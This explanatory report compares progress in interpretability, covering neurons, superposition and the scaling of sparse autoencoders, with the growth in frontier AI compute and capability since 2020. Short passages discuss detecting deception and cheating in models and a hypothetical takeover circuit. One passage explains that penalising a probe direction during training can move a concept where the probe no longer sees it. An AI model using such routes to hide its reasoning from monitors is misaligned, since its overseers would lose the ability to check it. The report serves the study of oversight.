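# Interpretability progress compared with the growth of frontier AI since 2020

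## What is being compared, and what a gap would mean

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network's internal numbers represent and how the network combines them into an answer. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Interpretability methods and frontier models have both changed a great deal since 2020. People who work on AI safety often ask whether the methods are catching up with the models or falling behind, and the answer depends on what one counts.

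The question arises because nobody writes a neural network's rules by hand. Instead, a training procedure gradually adjusts billions of numerical weights, also called parameters, to improve the network's predictions. The finished network works, but its weights have no labels explaining what they do. The size of a training run is usually measured by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, in FLOP (floating-point operations).

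### From text to activations

A language model predicts the next piece of a text. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. Lee (2024), in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, compares the vector to longitude and latitude. Just as two numbers fix a point on the earth's surface, thousands of numbers fix a word's place in a "word space" where "cat" lies close to "dog". Subtracting the vector for France from the vector for Paris and adding the vector for Italy gives the vector for Rome.

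The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two steps. An attention step moves information between positions, so the vector for "bank" can take in information from "river" earlier in the sentence. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) step then works on each position separately, computing intermediate numbers and using them to update the vector. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

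Activations are the numbers that the network computes at one point along this path while it processes an input. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which has 96 layers and a vector of 12,288 numbers at each position. A single token therefore produces about 1.2 million numbers between layers, not counting those computed inside the layers. Anyone who has the model can print all these numbers, but it is hard to know what they mean.

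### Neurons, features and circuits

A neuron in a language model is one of the intermediate numbers in the MLP step, which *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) calls a hidden unit of an MLP layer. Image networks have neurons too, and the clearest early examples come from InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in InceptionV1 that fire for curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at its own angle. When the researchers rotated an image that made one of these neurons fire, that neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next angle started.

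A neuron's activation in a language model can be positive or negative, and the two sides may have different functions. A neuron pole is one of these sides, treated as a unit with its own meaning. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives the example of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, whose negative pole pushes the model towards the token "John". It does this for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel.

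A feature is a direction in the activations that researchers take to represent one concept. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains this with an imaginary network of three neurons. Researchers feed it many texts about cats, average the activations and get (0.8, 0, 0.35). These numbers define an arrow in three-dimensional space, and the arrow's direction is a candidate for the network's "cat" feature.

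A probe is a simple classifier that learns from activations to detect one property. To detect cats, it multiplies each number in the activation by the matching number in the cat direction and adds up the results. An activation of (0.8, 0, 0.35) scores 0.76, one of (0.1, 0.9, 0) scores 0.08, and a threshold between them separates cat from not-cat. As Astral Codex Ten points out, the probe can be no better than the texts used to train it. It also reveals very little about how the network would answer a veterinary question.

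Many neurons seem to represent more than one concept. InceptionV1, for example, contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several things that seem unrelated, and Olah and colleagues regarded such neurons as a major obstacle to interpretability. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them combines 25 connections between meanings, which nobody can examine separately.

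The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. Olah and colleagues thought they saw this in InceptionV1, where one layer has a neuron for cars alone and the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs do not appear together, later layers can still distinguish them.

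Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* shows how two neurons could represent five concepts. A simple version has five arrows of equal length, 72 degrees apart, in a plane whose two axes are the neurons. One arrow alone is easy to recognise, although it also registers on each of its neighbours at about 31% of full strength (the cosine of 72 degrees). If two arrows are active at once and a third lies between them, their sum points exactly along the third at about 62% of full strength, so "dog" and "heart" together might be read as "apple". With thousands of neurons, the arrows interfere much less, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

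Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is only one possible cause of it, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* emphasizes. If two features lay along the two diagonals of a two-neuron plane, both neurons would respond to both features, even though there are no more features than neurons. The cause is also in dispute. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argued that he and others had misread the evidence for superposition, including the cat-and-car neuron.

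If features do share neurons, individual neuron activations are the wrong components to read. Anthropic (2023), which develops the Claude models, reached that conclusion and looked for better ones. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) became the dominant tool in this search. It is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, whose entries are called latents. Training rewards the SAE for producing a sum close to the original and for leaving most latents at zero. In the three-neuron network, an SAE might rewrite (0.8, 0.9, 0.35) as the "cat" latent (0.8, 0, 0.35) plus 0.9 times another latent (0, 1, 0). Someone would then have to work out what the second latent means by looking at the texts that activate it.

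*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs revealed additional curve detectors in InceptionV1, filling gaps in the known set of angles, and split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings. Anthropic also used SAEs to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. Lee recounts that when the company boosted this feature, the chatbot brought the bridge into every answer.

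A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In InceptionV1, for example, a small circuit detects cars by connecting a car neuron to neurons in earlier layers that detect wheels and windows. The car neuron's weights make it respond to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. An explanation of a circuit can be tested rigorously by using it to rebuild the circuit. Olah and colleagues set all the weights for the curve detectors by hand, following their own account of how the circuit works, and got a detector that behaved much like the original.

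### Why the count starts in 2020

Interpretability and frontier AI each have a landmark paper from 2020, both from OpenAI. "Zoom In", published on 10 March, proposed that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect them into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. It described all three claims as speculative. The GPT-3 paper followed in May.

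GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier non-sparse language model. It became famous for doing new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, without further training. Its predecessor, GPT-2, was over 100 times smaller and, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), mostly lacked this ability. Brown and colleagues reported that the ability rose steadily with size across a series of smaller models, which gave developers a reason to keep scaling.

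Interpretability research began before 2020 (Olah had started tracing neurons through their weights in 2018), but *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* treats the work on InceptionV1 as the original project of mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to reverse-engineer a network's computations. *Zoom In* reports that, after thousands of hours of study, researchers had "only scratched the surface" of this single vision model, which was six years old and could not read or write text. So there was already a gap in 2020, and the question is how it has changed since.

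### Three gaps

The coverage gap is how much of a current frontier model remains unexplained. We can measure it as a share, such as the percentage of neurons without an explanation, or as an amount, such as the number of those neurons. The share can fall while the number rises if the total number of neurons grows fast enough. The forum post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) gives an example, though it concerns the neurons a model needs, not the neurons anyone has explained. It measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. Across the Gemma 3 family of open models, the share fell with size from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose about twentyfold. The author is pseudonymous and the result is new, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

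The lag is the distance, in time or as a factor of training compute, between the frontier and the largest model that researchers have analysed to a given depth. The definition must specify depth because probing for one property takes far less work than mapping a model's circuits. The lag also depends on whether models are compared by release date or by capability. Lee describes Claude 3 Sonnet, in May 2024, as both a modern frontier model and a member of the class of GPT-3.5, a model from 2022. The lag at that time was a couple of months by release date but well over a year by capability.

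The adequacy gap is the distance between what interpretability tools can detect and what a safety decision would need. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes what might be needed, with developers switching off the parts of a model that produce cheating or deception and scanning it in real time while people use it. How much is enough depends on the decision. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical company that wants a hiring model to ignore race, and notes that removing 90% of the model's ability to consider race might not satisfy a court. Partial knowledge can also miss what matters. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, worries that a sensible reading of each neuron will not guarantee a complete picture. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that plays a part in a plan to take over the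 world whenever it fires together with a neuron for socks.

One of these gaps can shrink while another grows or barely changes. If a laboratory trains an SAE on its newest model in the week of release, the lag drops almost to zero. But if that model is much larger than the last one and the SAE captures a smaller share of it, the coverage gap grows. If a team builds a probe that reliably detects one kind of deception, the adequacy gap narrows for any decision that depends on detecting it. The coverage gap hardly changes, because the probe explains almost nothing else about the model.

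The adequacy gap can also widen even if no one's knowledge changes. According to Astral Codex Ten, if developers penalise a model during training whenever its activations point in the cat direction, training tends to move the concept to another direction. The model still uses the concept, but the old probe no longer detects it.

### Why growth rates do not divide

Dividing the growth rate of training compute by the growth rate of an interpretability score does not give a useful measure of the gap, because the score may have a ceiling that compute lacks. A common score for SAEs is variance explained, the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction reproduces, which cannot exceed 100%. A score that starts at 50% can at most double. If compute grew tenfold over the same period, the division would give a gap of five even if researchers had reached a perfect reconstruction.

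A better measure is the unexplained amount, N × (1 − s), where N is the amount there is to explain and s is the explained share. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount to explain | 100 | 1,000 | tenfold |
| Explained share | 50% | 75% | up by half |
| Explained amount | 50 | 750 | fifteenfold |
| Unexplained share | 50% | 25% | down by half |
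| Unexplained amount | 50 | 250 | fivefold |

If models grow tenfold while the share of them that researchers can explain rises from 50% to 75%, researchers understand fifteen times as much as before and the unexplained share halves, but the unexplained amount still grows fivefold. An optimist could accurately cite the first two changes, and a pessimist the third. To keep the unexplained amount from growing, researchers would have to explain 95% of the larger models, and 99.5% after another tenfold increase.

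The weak point of the calculation is N, because nobody knows whether ten times the compute means ten times as much to explain. Some of what a larger model contains may already be familiar. Olah and colleagues wrote that if the same features form in every network, researchers could build something like a periodic table of features and reuse it. Otherwise, they wrote, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". High variance explained also doesn't prove understanding, since an SAE can reproduce activations accurately with latents that nobody can interpret.

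### Results and resources

Output measures of interpretability track what researchers understand or can detect, such as neurons with a tested explanation or hidden flaws that an audit finds. Input measures track the people, money and computing that go into the work. For frontier AI, training compute is an input, and capability, meaning the range and difficulty of the tasks a model can do, is an output. Capability scores often have a ceiling. GPT-3 answered 71.2% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, when given a few examples, so no later model could score more than about 1.4 times as high.

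Interpretability's inputs are easier to count than its progress. "Zoom In" reported in 2020 that researchers in the field did not agree on how to evaluate their work. Some wanted benchmarks, others wanted studies with human users, and the paper favored claims about a network that an experiment could refute. Spending is a poor substitute for any of these. According to Astral Codex Ten, tens of millions of dollars went into the field after the first successes with SAEs in 2023, but by 2024 and 2025 researchers were confused again, because methods that had worked on artificially simple networks failed on real language models.

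## Growth of frontier compute and capability, 2020 to 2026

Frontier models have grown by every available measure since 2020, but the measures cover different years. Estimates of training compute go back furthest and stop in mid-2025. Good measures of capability begin with GPT-4 in 2023 and continue into 2026, when some started becoming unreliable.

### Training compute

Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI trained the model's 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of text, and training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how each weight should change.

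OpenAI did not publish the corresponding numbers for GPT-4, and most figures for later models are outsiders' estimates. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development, estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 (March 2023) and about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025). Training compute therefore grew by a factor of roughly 1,700 from GPT-3 to Grok 4, in a little over five years, or 4.3 times a year. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier models in general grows four to five times a year. If the true figure for Grok 4 were half as large, the growth from GPT-3 would still be 3.7 times a year.

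No comparable estimate exists for the closed models of 2026. Extending the trend gives about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP for mid-2026, but this figure assumes that growth continued at the same pace, so it is not evidence that it did.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

AI systems improve so quickly that no single test can compare an early one with a late one. On a hard test the early system scores near zero, and on an easy test the late one scores near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks. Its statistical model assigns each system a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, fitted so that the difference between them predicts the system's score along an S-shaped curve. In the simplest case, a system scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 73% when it is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. Epoch AI then fixes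 the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The index is useful for ranking models and noticing a change of pace, but much less useful for judging how many times better one model is than another. Its zero point is arbitrary, so a model that scores 160 is not a third more capable than one that scores 120. Even the differences between scores depend on the assumed curve.

In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, GPT-4 scores 126.2 (90% interval 120.8 to 130.1). OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) scores 142.7 (140.9 to 143.7), and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) has the highest score, 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8). GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) is less than a point behind, so the order at the top is uncertain. Llama 3.1-8B, the smaller open model with the "John" neuron, scores 115.4 on the same scale, about 11 points below GPT-4.

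Progress on the index has sped up. Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. The best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year. A separate Epoch AI analysis, with data back to December 2021, finds a similar recent pace of about 15 points a year, up from about 8 before April 2024. The first reasoning models came out five months after that date, which leaves some doubt about whether they caused the speedup.

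### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, measures capability by how long tasks take humans. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model is predicted to complete with 50% probability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI model six times on each task, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50%. The result measures how hard a task the model can do, not how long the model takes, which is usually much less time. Success rates vary among tasks of similar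 length. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives task lengths of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). That is a 180-fold increase in just under three years, or a doubling about every 4.6 months.

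Published doubling times differ because they cover different periods. METR's original paper found a doubling about every seven months since 2019. After METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put the recent rate at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. In November 2026, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* gave a doubling time of four months for the original plot.

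### Where the measurements fail

METR's method needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving little to show where its success rate falls off, so the confidence interval for its time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. Lee points out that this makes it unclear whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real. The long-run trend is less uncertain, since the average doubling time since GPT-4 would be about 5.6 months at the low end of that interval and about 3.5 months at the high end.

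In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, an even stronger Anthropic model, to its chart. The same day, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Horizons published at different times are also not directly comparable. When METR (2026) moved to the larger suite in January, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had already measured. In March it corrected an error in regularization, the part of the curve fitting that discourages extreme slopes. One explanation on METR's page still gives GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes, while Lee's figure from April is 3 hours, though GPT-5 itself did not improve in between. Comparing an early model's horizon from one edition with a late model's from another therefore mixes real progress with changes in method.

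*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. It found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Most of the distance between GPT-4 and o1 falls in this easier range, so the raw horizons probably exaggerate that improvement compared with later ones.

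The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

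A bigger disagreement is about what the tasks represent. METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers a computer can check, unlike most work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own research. Agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview is 4 hours, and Naam calculates that extrapolations to newer models are 33 and 41 times the company figures.

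Some of this difference arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert in the task's field may be up to ten times faster. That still leaves a factor of three or four, which seems to me too large for us to treat METR's hours as hours of ordinary research work.

Agents have nonetheless improved rapidly at real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that from March to October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

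*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes new measurements that METR published on 20 November 2026. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

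Ordinary benchmarks have saturated even faster. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from about 10% to 25% during 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. When ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning the rules of unfamiliar games, came out in March 2026, no frontier model reached 1%, but six months later Astra scored 99.9%.

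Astra got that last score with special supporting software, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. It scored 62.7% with the neutral software, which left some room for improvement, though not much for a test that was only six months old.

### Gains that pretraining compute does not show

Until 2024, developers improved language models mainly by pretraining larger ones on more text. Reasoning models added a second source of improvement, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. The trained model also uses more computing power on each question because it reasons at length before answering.

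DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same pretrained network as its earlier model V3. In Epoch AI's data, V3 scores 133.1 and R1, released less than a month later, scores 139.7. At the old rate of 6 points a year, that gain would have taken more than a year. GPT-4.5, the last model in Epoch AI's non-reasoning series, scored 137.6 in February 2025, five points below o1 from the previous December.

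Bengio and colleagues likewise concluded that the gains of 2025 came largely without larger training runs. It is less certain how general those gains are. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. All three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics. The fourth is a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but it had little data from before reasoning models.

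This faster pace may not last. While reinforcement learning takes up a small part of the computing budget, a developer can increase it tenfold without spending much more overall. Once it takes up a large part, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to a slower trend in 2026 or 2027.

Evidence from 2026 does not yet show such a slowdown. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and published their findings in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research probably explained most of the current speed-up,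 and was confident that faster scaling of training compute was not the reason.

I would treat the 1.9 estimate as provisional. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis choices. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Part of the measured acceleration comes from unreleased Anthropic models, which outside researchers cannot examine.

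For interpretability, the change means that compute is less closely related to how much there is to explain. R1 has as many neurons as V3, so counting neurons would not show the difference between them. Long reasoning also multiplies the activations behind each answer, even when the network stays the same size. At GPT-3's 1.2 million numbers per token, 10,000 tokens of reasoning would produce 12 billion numbers.

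| Measure | Early reading | Latest usable reading | Growth | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | GPT-3 (2020): 3 × 10²³ FLOP; GPT-4 (2023): 2 × 10²⁵ | Grok 4 (July 2025): 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | About 4 times a year | No estimates for closed 2026 models |
| ECI, with 90% interval | GPT-4: 126 (121–130) | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026): 162 (159–166) | 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, 14 for reasoning models | Arbitrary zero, so ratios mean nothing |
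| METR 50% time horizon | GPT-4: 4 minutes | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026): 12 hours (5–66 hours) | Doubling every 7 months since 2019, about 4 months recently | Unreliable above 16 hours; editions differ |

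## How well sparse autoencoders reconstruct larger and larger models

Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on models ranging from a one-layer toy model to GPT-4 and measured how accurately the SAEs reproduce the models' activations. These measurements bear on the coverage gap because an SAE's latents cannot explain the part of an activation that the SAE fails to reproduce. Its accuracy is therefore an upper limit on what the latents could explain. SAEs have grown enormously since 2023, but larger ones reduce the error only slowly, and some error may remain in even the largest SAE that anyone could afford to train.

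### From an activation to a sum of latents

An SAE reads the activations at one point in the model under study, usually the residual stream, the vector that passes from layer to layer. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a paper from OpenAI, describe the basic design. The encoder compares the activation x with one direction per latent and gives each latent a score:

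z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

Each row of W_enc works like a probe for one latent. The b terms are offsets that the SAE learns, and ReLU turns negative scores into zeros. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its score and adds up the results to get the reconstruction x̂:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Training adjusts all these numbers to make a loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

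Here ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, and λ‖z‖₁, the L1 penalty, is a constant times the sum of all the scores. Without the penalty, the SAE could use thousands of latents on every token, and the scores would be no easier to interpret than the original activation.

The L1 penalty lowers the scores of useful latents as well as unneeded ones, so the reconstruction is too weak even when the SAE has picked the right latents. Suppose the encoder gives four latents the scores 1.0, 0.9, 0.2 and −0.4, and only the first two belong in the sum. ReLU removes the −0.4, and the penalty pushes training to remove the 0.2, but it also pushes down the first two scores. For a latent whose direction has length one and whose correct score is a, training minimises (a − z)² + λz, where z is the score the SAE gives it. This is smallest at z = a − λ/2, so with λ =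 0.2 the score is 0.1 too low.

TopK avoids this by keeping the k largest scores and setting the others to zero. With k = 2, the four scores become 1.0, 0.9, 0 and 0. The loss is only the squared distance, and the researcher directly sets the number of active latents. In tests on GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that TopK reconstructed activations better than the ReLU design at the same sparsity, and that its advantage grew with the size of the dictionary. TopK's drawback is that it gives every token exactly k latents, whether the token is a comma or a technical term.

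JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold and sets any score below it to zero. In the example, a threshold of 0.3 would also leave 1.0 and 0.9. The penalty counts the active latents regardless of the size of their scores, so it does not shrink the scores. The number of active latents can vary from token to token. The thresholds are harder to train because a score that jumps from zero to its full value leaves no smooth slope for training to follow, so researchers have to approximate one.

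All these designs can suffer from dead latents, which stop activating during training and never start again. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE, partly by training dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones missed. Total latent counts can therefore be misleading. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has more than twice as many latents as OpenAI's for GPT-4 (34 million versus 16 million), but fewer live ones (about 12 million versus about 15 million).

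### What the scores measure

L0 is the average number of active latents per token. Mean squared error (MSE) is the squared distance between activation and reconstruction, averaged over many tokens. Gao and colleagues normalise it by dividing by the error from always guessing the average activation. If that error is 10 and the SAE's is 3, the normalised error is 0.3. Variance explained is one minus the normalised error, or 70% in this example.

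A good reconstruction score means little without L0 and the dictionary size. Reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches the number of entries in the activation vector. It is also trivial with a single active latent if the dictionary is infinitely large, because some latent will always point exactly at the activation. Gao and colleagues call such a dictionary "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

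Loss recovered measures how much the errors matter to the model. Researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction while the model is running, let the remaining layers finish the computation, and see how well the model predicts the next token. They compare the result with the intact model and with a run in which they set the activation to zero:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

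Each L is a prediction loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 when intact and 12.0 when the activation is set to zero. An SAE that raises the loss to 2.5 recovers 95% of the gap. Despite that high score, the damage is large, because a 0.5 increase in loss lowers the model's typical probability for the correct token by 39%.

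Loss recovered can make a reconstruction look better than it is, because the baseline sets the residual stream to zero. This wipes out everything the model has computed up to that layer, so even a crude reconstruction does far better. Gao and colleagues therefore preferred to measure the compute needed to train a model that predicts as well as the original does with the reconstruction spliced in. Their 16-million-latent SAE recovers 98.2% of GPT-4's loss, but GPT-4 with the reconstruction spliced in predicts only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

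By Epoch AI's estimate, 10% of GPT-4's training compute would be about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or seven times the compute used to train GPT-3. Training compute took about 19 months to grow tenfold between GPT-3 and Grok 4. The performance lost by using this SAE at a single layer of GPT-4 was therefore equivalent to more than a year and a half of growth in frontier training compute. Replacing the activations at every layer would presumably reduce performance further, since each layer would receive the errors of the ones before it.

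MSE alone does not show how much SAE errors affect a model's predictions, because errors of the same size can raise the prediction loss by different amounts. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, describe Wes Gurnee's finding that SAE errors raised the loss more than random errors of equal size. The difference disappeared in follow-up work by others, which compared SAE errors with errors in the direction between two real activations instead of a random direction. SAE errors may therefore be no worse than other realistic errors.

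### From a one-layer model to Gemma 3

Anthropic trained its 2023 dictionaries on a single-layer language model, and it was unclear whether the method would work on much larger models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, first published by Anthropic in 2024, Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues (2026) answered this question by training SAEs with up to 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They found features that respond to the same concept in several languages, and in images as well as text. These SAEs are usually said to explain about 65% of the variance, though that figure is best treated as approximate.

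OpenAI trained its GPT-4 SAE on 40 billion tokens, at a layer five-sixths of the way through the network. Within about a year, researchers had gone from applying SAEs to toy models to applying them to frontier models such as GPT-4. Model size was no longer the main obstacle to using the method, although this SAE covered only one layer, which is far short of the whole model.

Google DeepMind later publicly released SAEs for a wider range of layers and models. Gemma Scope (2024) provides JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, an open model, and for selected layers of the 27-billion-parameter version. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of the newer Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also includes skip-transcoders, relatives of SAEs that help researchers trace circuits.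 According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, each SAE trained on a pretrained model has a matching version for the chat model.

Google DeepMind (2025) emphasized "full coverage at scale" when it released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. The coverage is much better than before, but the largest model covered is no larger than the largest in the first Gemma Scope and has less than a sixth of GPT-3's parameters. The same team has also given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

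The scores from these releases cannot be plotted as a single curve of accuracy against model size because they measure different things. The work on the one-layer model reported loss recovered, which cannot be converted into variance explained. Even reconstruction errors may not be comparable. Gao and colleagues divide by the error from always guessing the average activation, while *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) divides each token's error by the squared length of its activation and drops the most extreme 5% of tokens at either end.

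Reconstruction error also depends on the choice of tokens and layer. Gao and colleagues found that tokens later in a text are harder to reconstruct, and they used passages of only 64 tokens. Engels and colleagues tested SAEs only on tokens after the 200th. Zaher and colleagues report that in Gemma 2 the error rises through the early layers, peaks near the middle, falls, and then rises sharply at the end. Reconstruction was therefore a different problem for an SAE on the middle layer of Claude than for one five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, even apart from the difference between the models.

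Reconstruction results can be compared reliably only within a single study, where the model, layer, text and number of active latents stay the same while the dictionary size changes. These comparisons can show how quickly reconstruction improves as the dictionary grows, but not whether Anthropic's SAEs reconstructed Claude 3 Sonnet's activations better than OpenAI's SAEs reconstructed GPT-4's.

### How much a larger dictionary helps

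Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to the normalised error of their GPT-4 dictionaries, with n for the number of latents and k for the number active on each token:

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

The fitted constants are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. For k = 32, the formula reduces to roughly

L = 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20

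The term containing n shrinks as the dictionary grows, while the 0.20 stays constant. Going from about 1 million latents to 16.8 million cuts the shrinking term from 0.157 to 0.100 and the total error from 0.36 to 0.30. Sixteen times as many latents therefore raise the variance explained from 64% to 70%, and the maximum under the fit is 80%.

| Latents | Error with 32 active | Error with 128 active |
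|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16.8 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 1 billion | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| No limit (floor) | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Allowing 128 active latents instead of 32 reduces the error more than making the dictionary sixteen times larger, but a person then has to read four times as many latents to understand one token. The last two rows are extrapolations far beyond anything the researchers trained. The row for 16.8 million is also a prediction, because OpenAI ran out of computing time before its largest SAE had finished improving and excluded that SAE from the fit.

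When k = 32, halving the part of the error that shrinks as latents are added takes about 71 times as many latents. Larger SAEs also need more training tokens. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens grows roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents, so an SAE with 16 times as many latents needs six times as many tokens and nearly 100 times as much computing.

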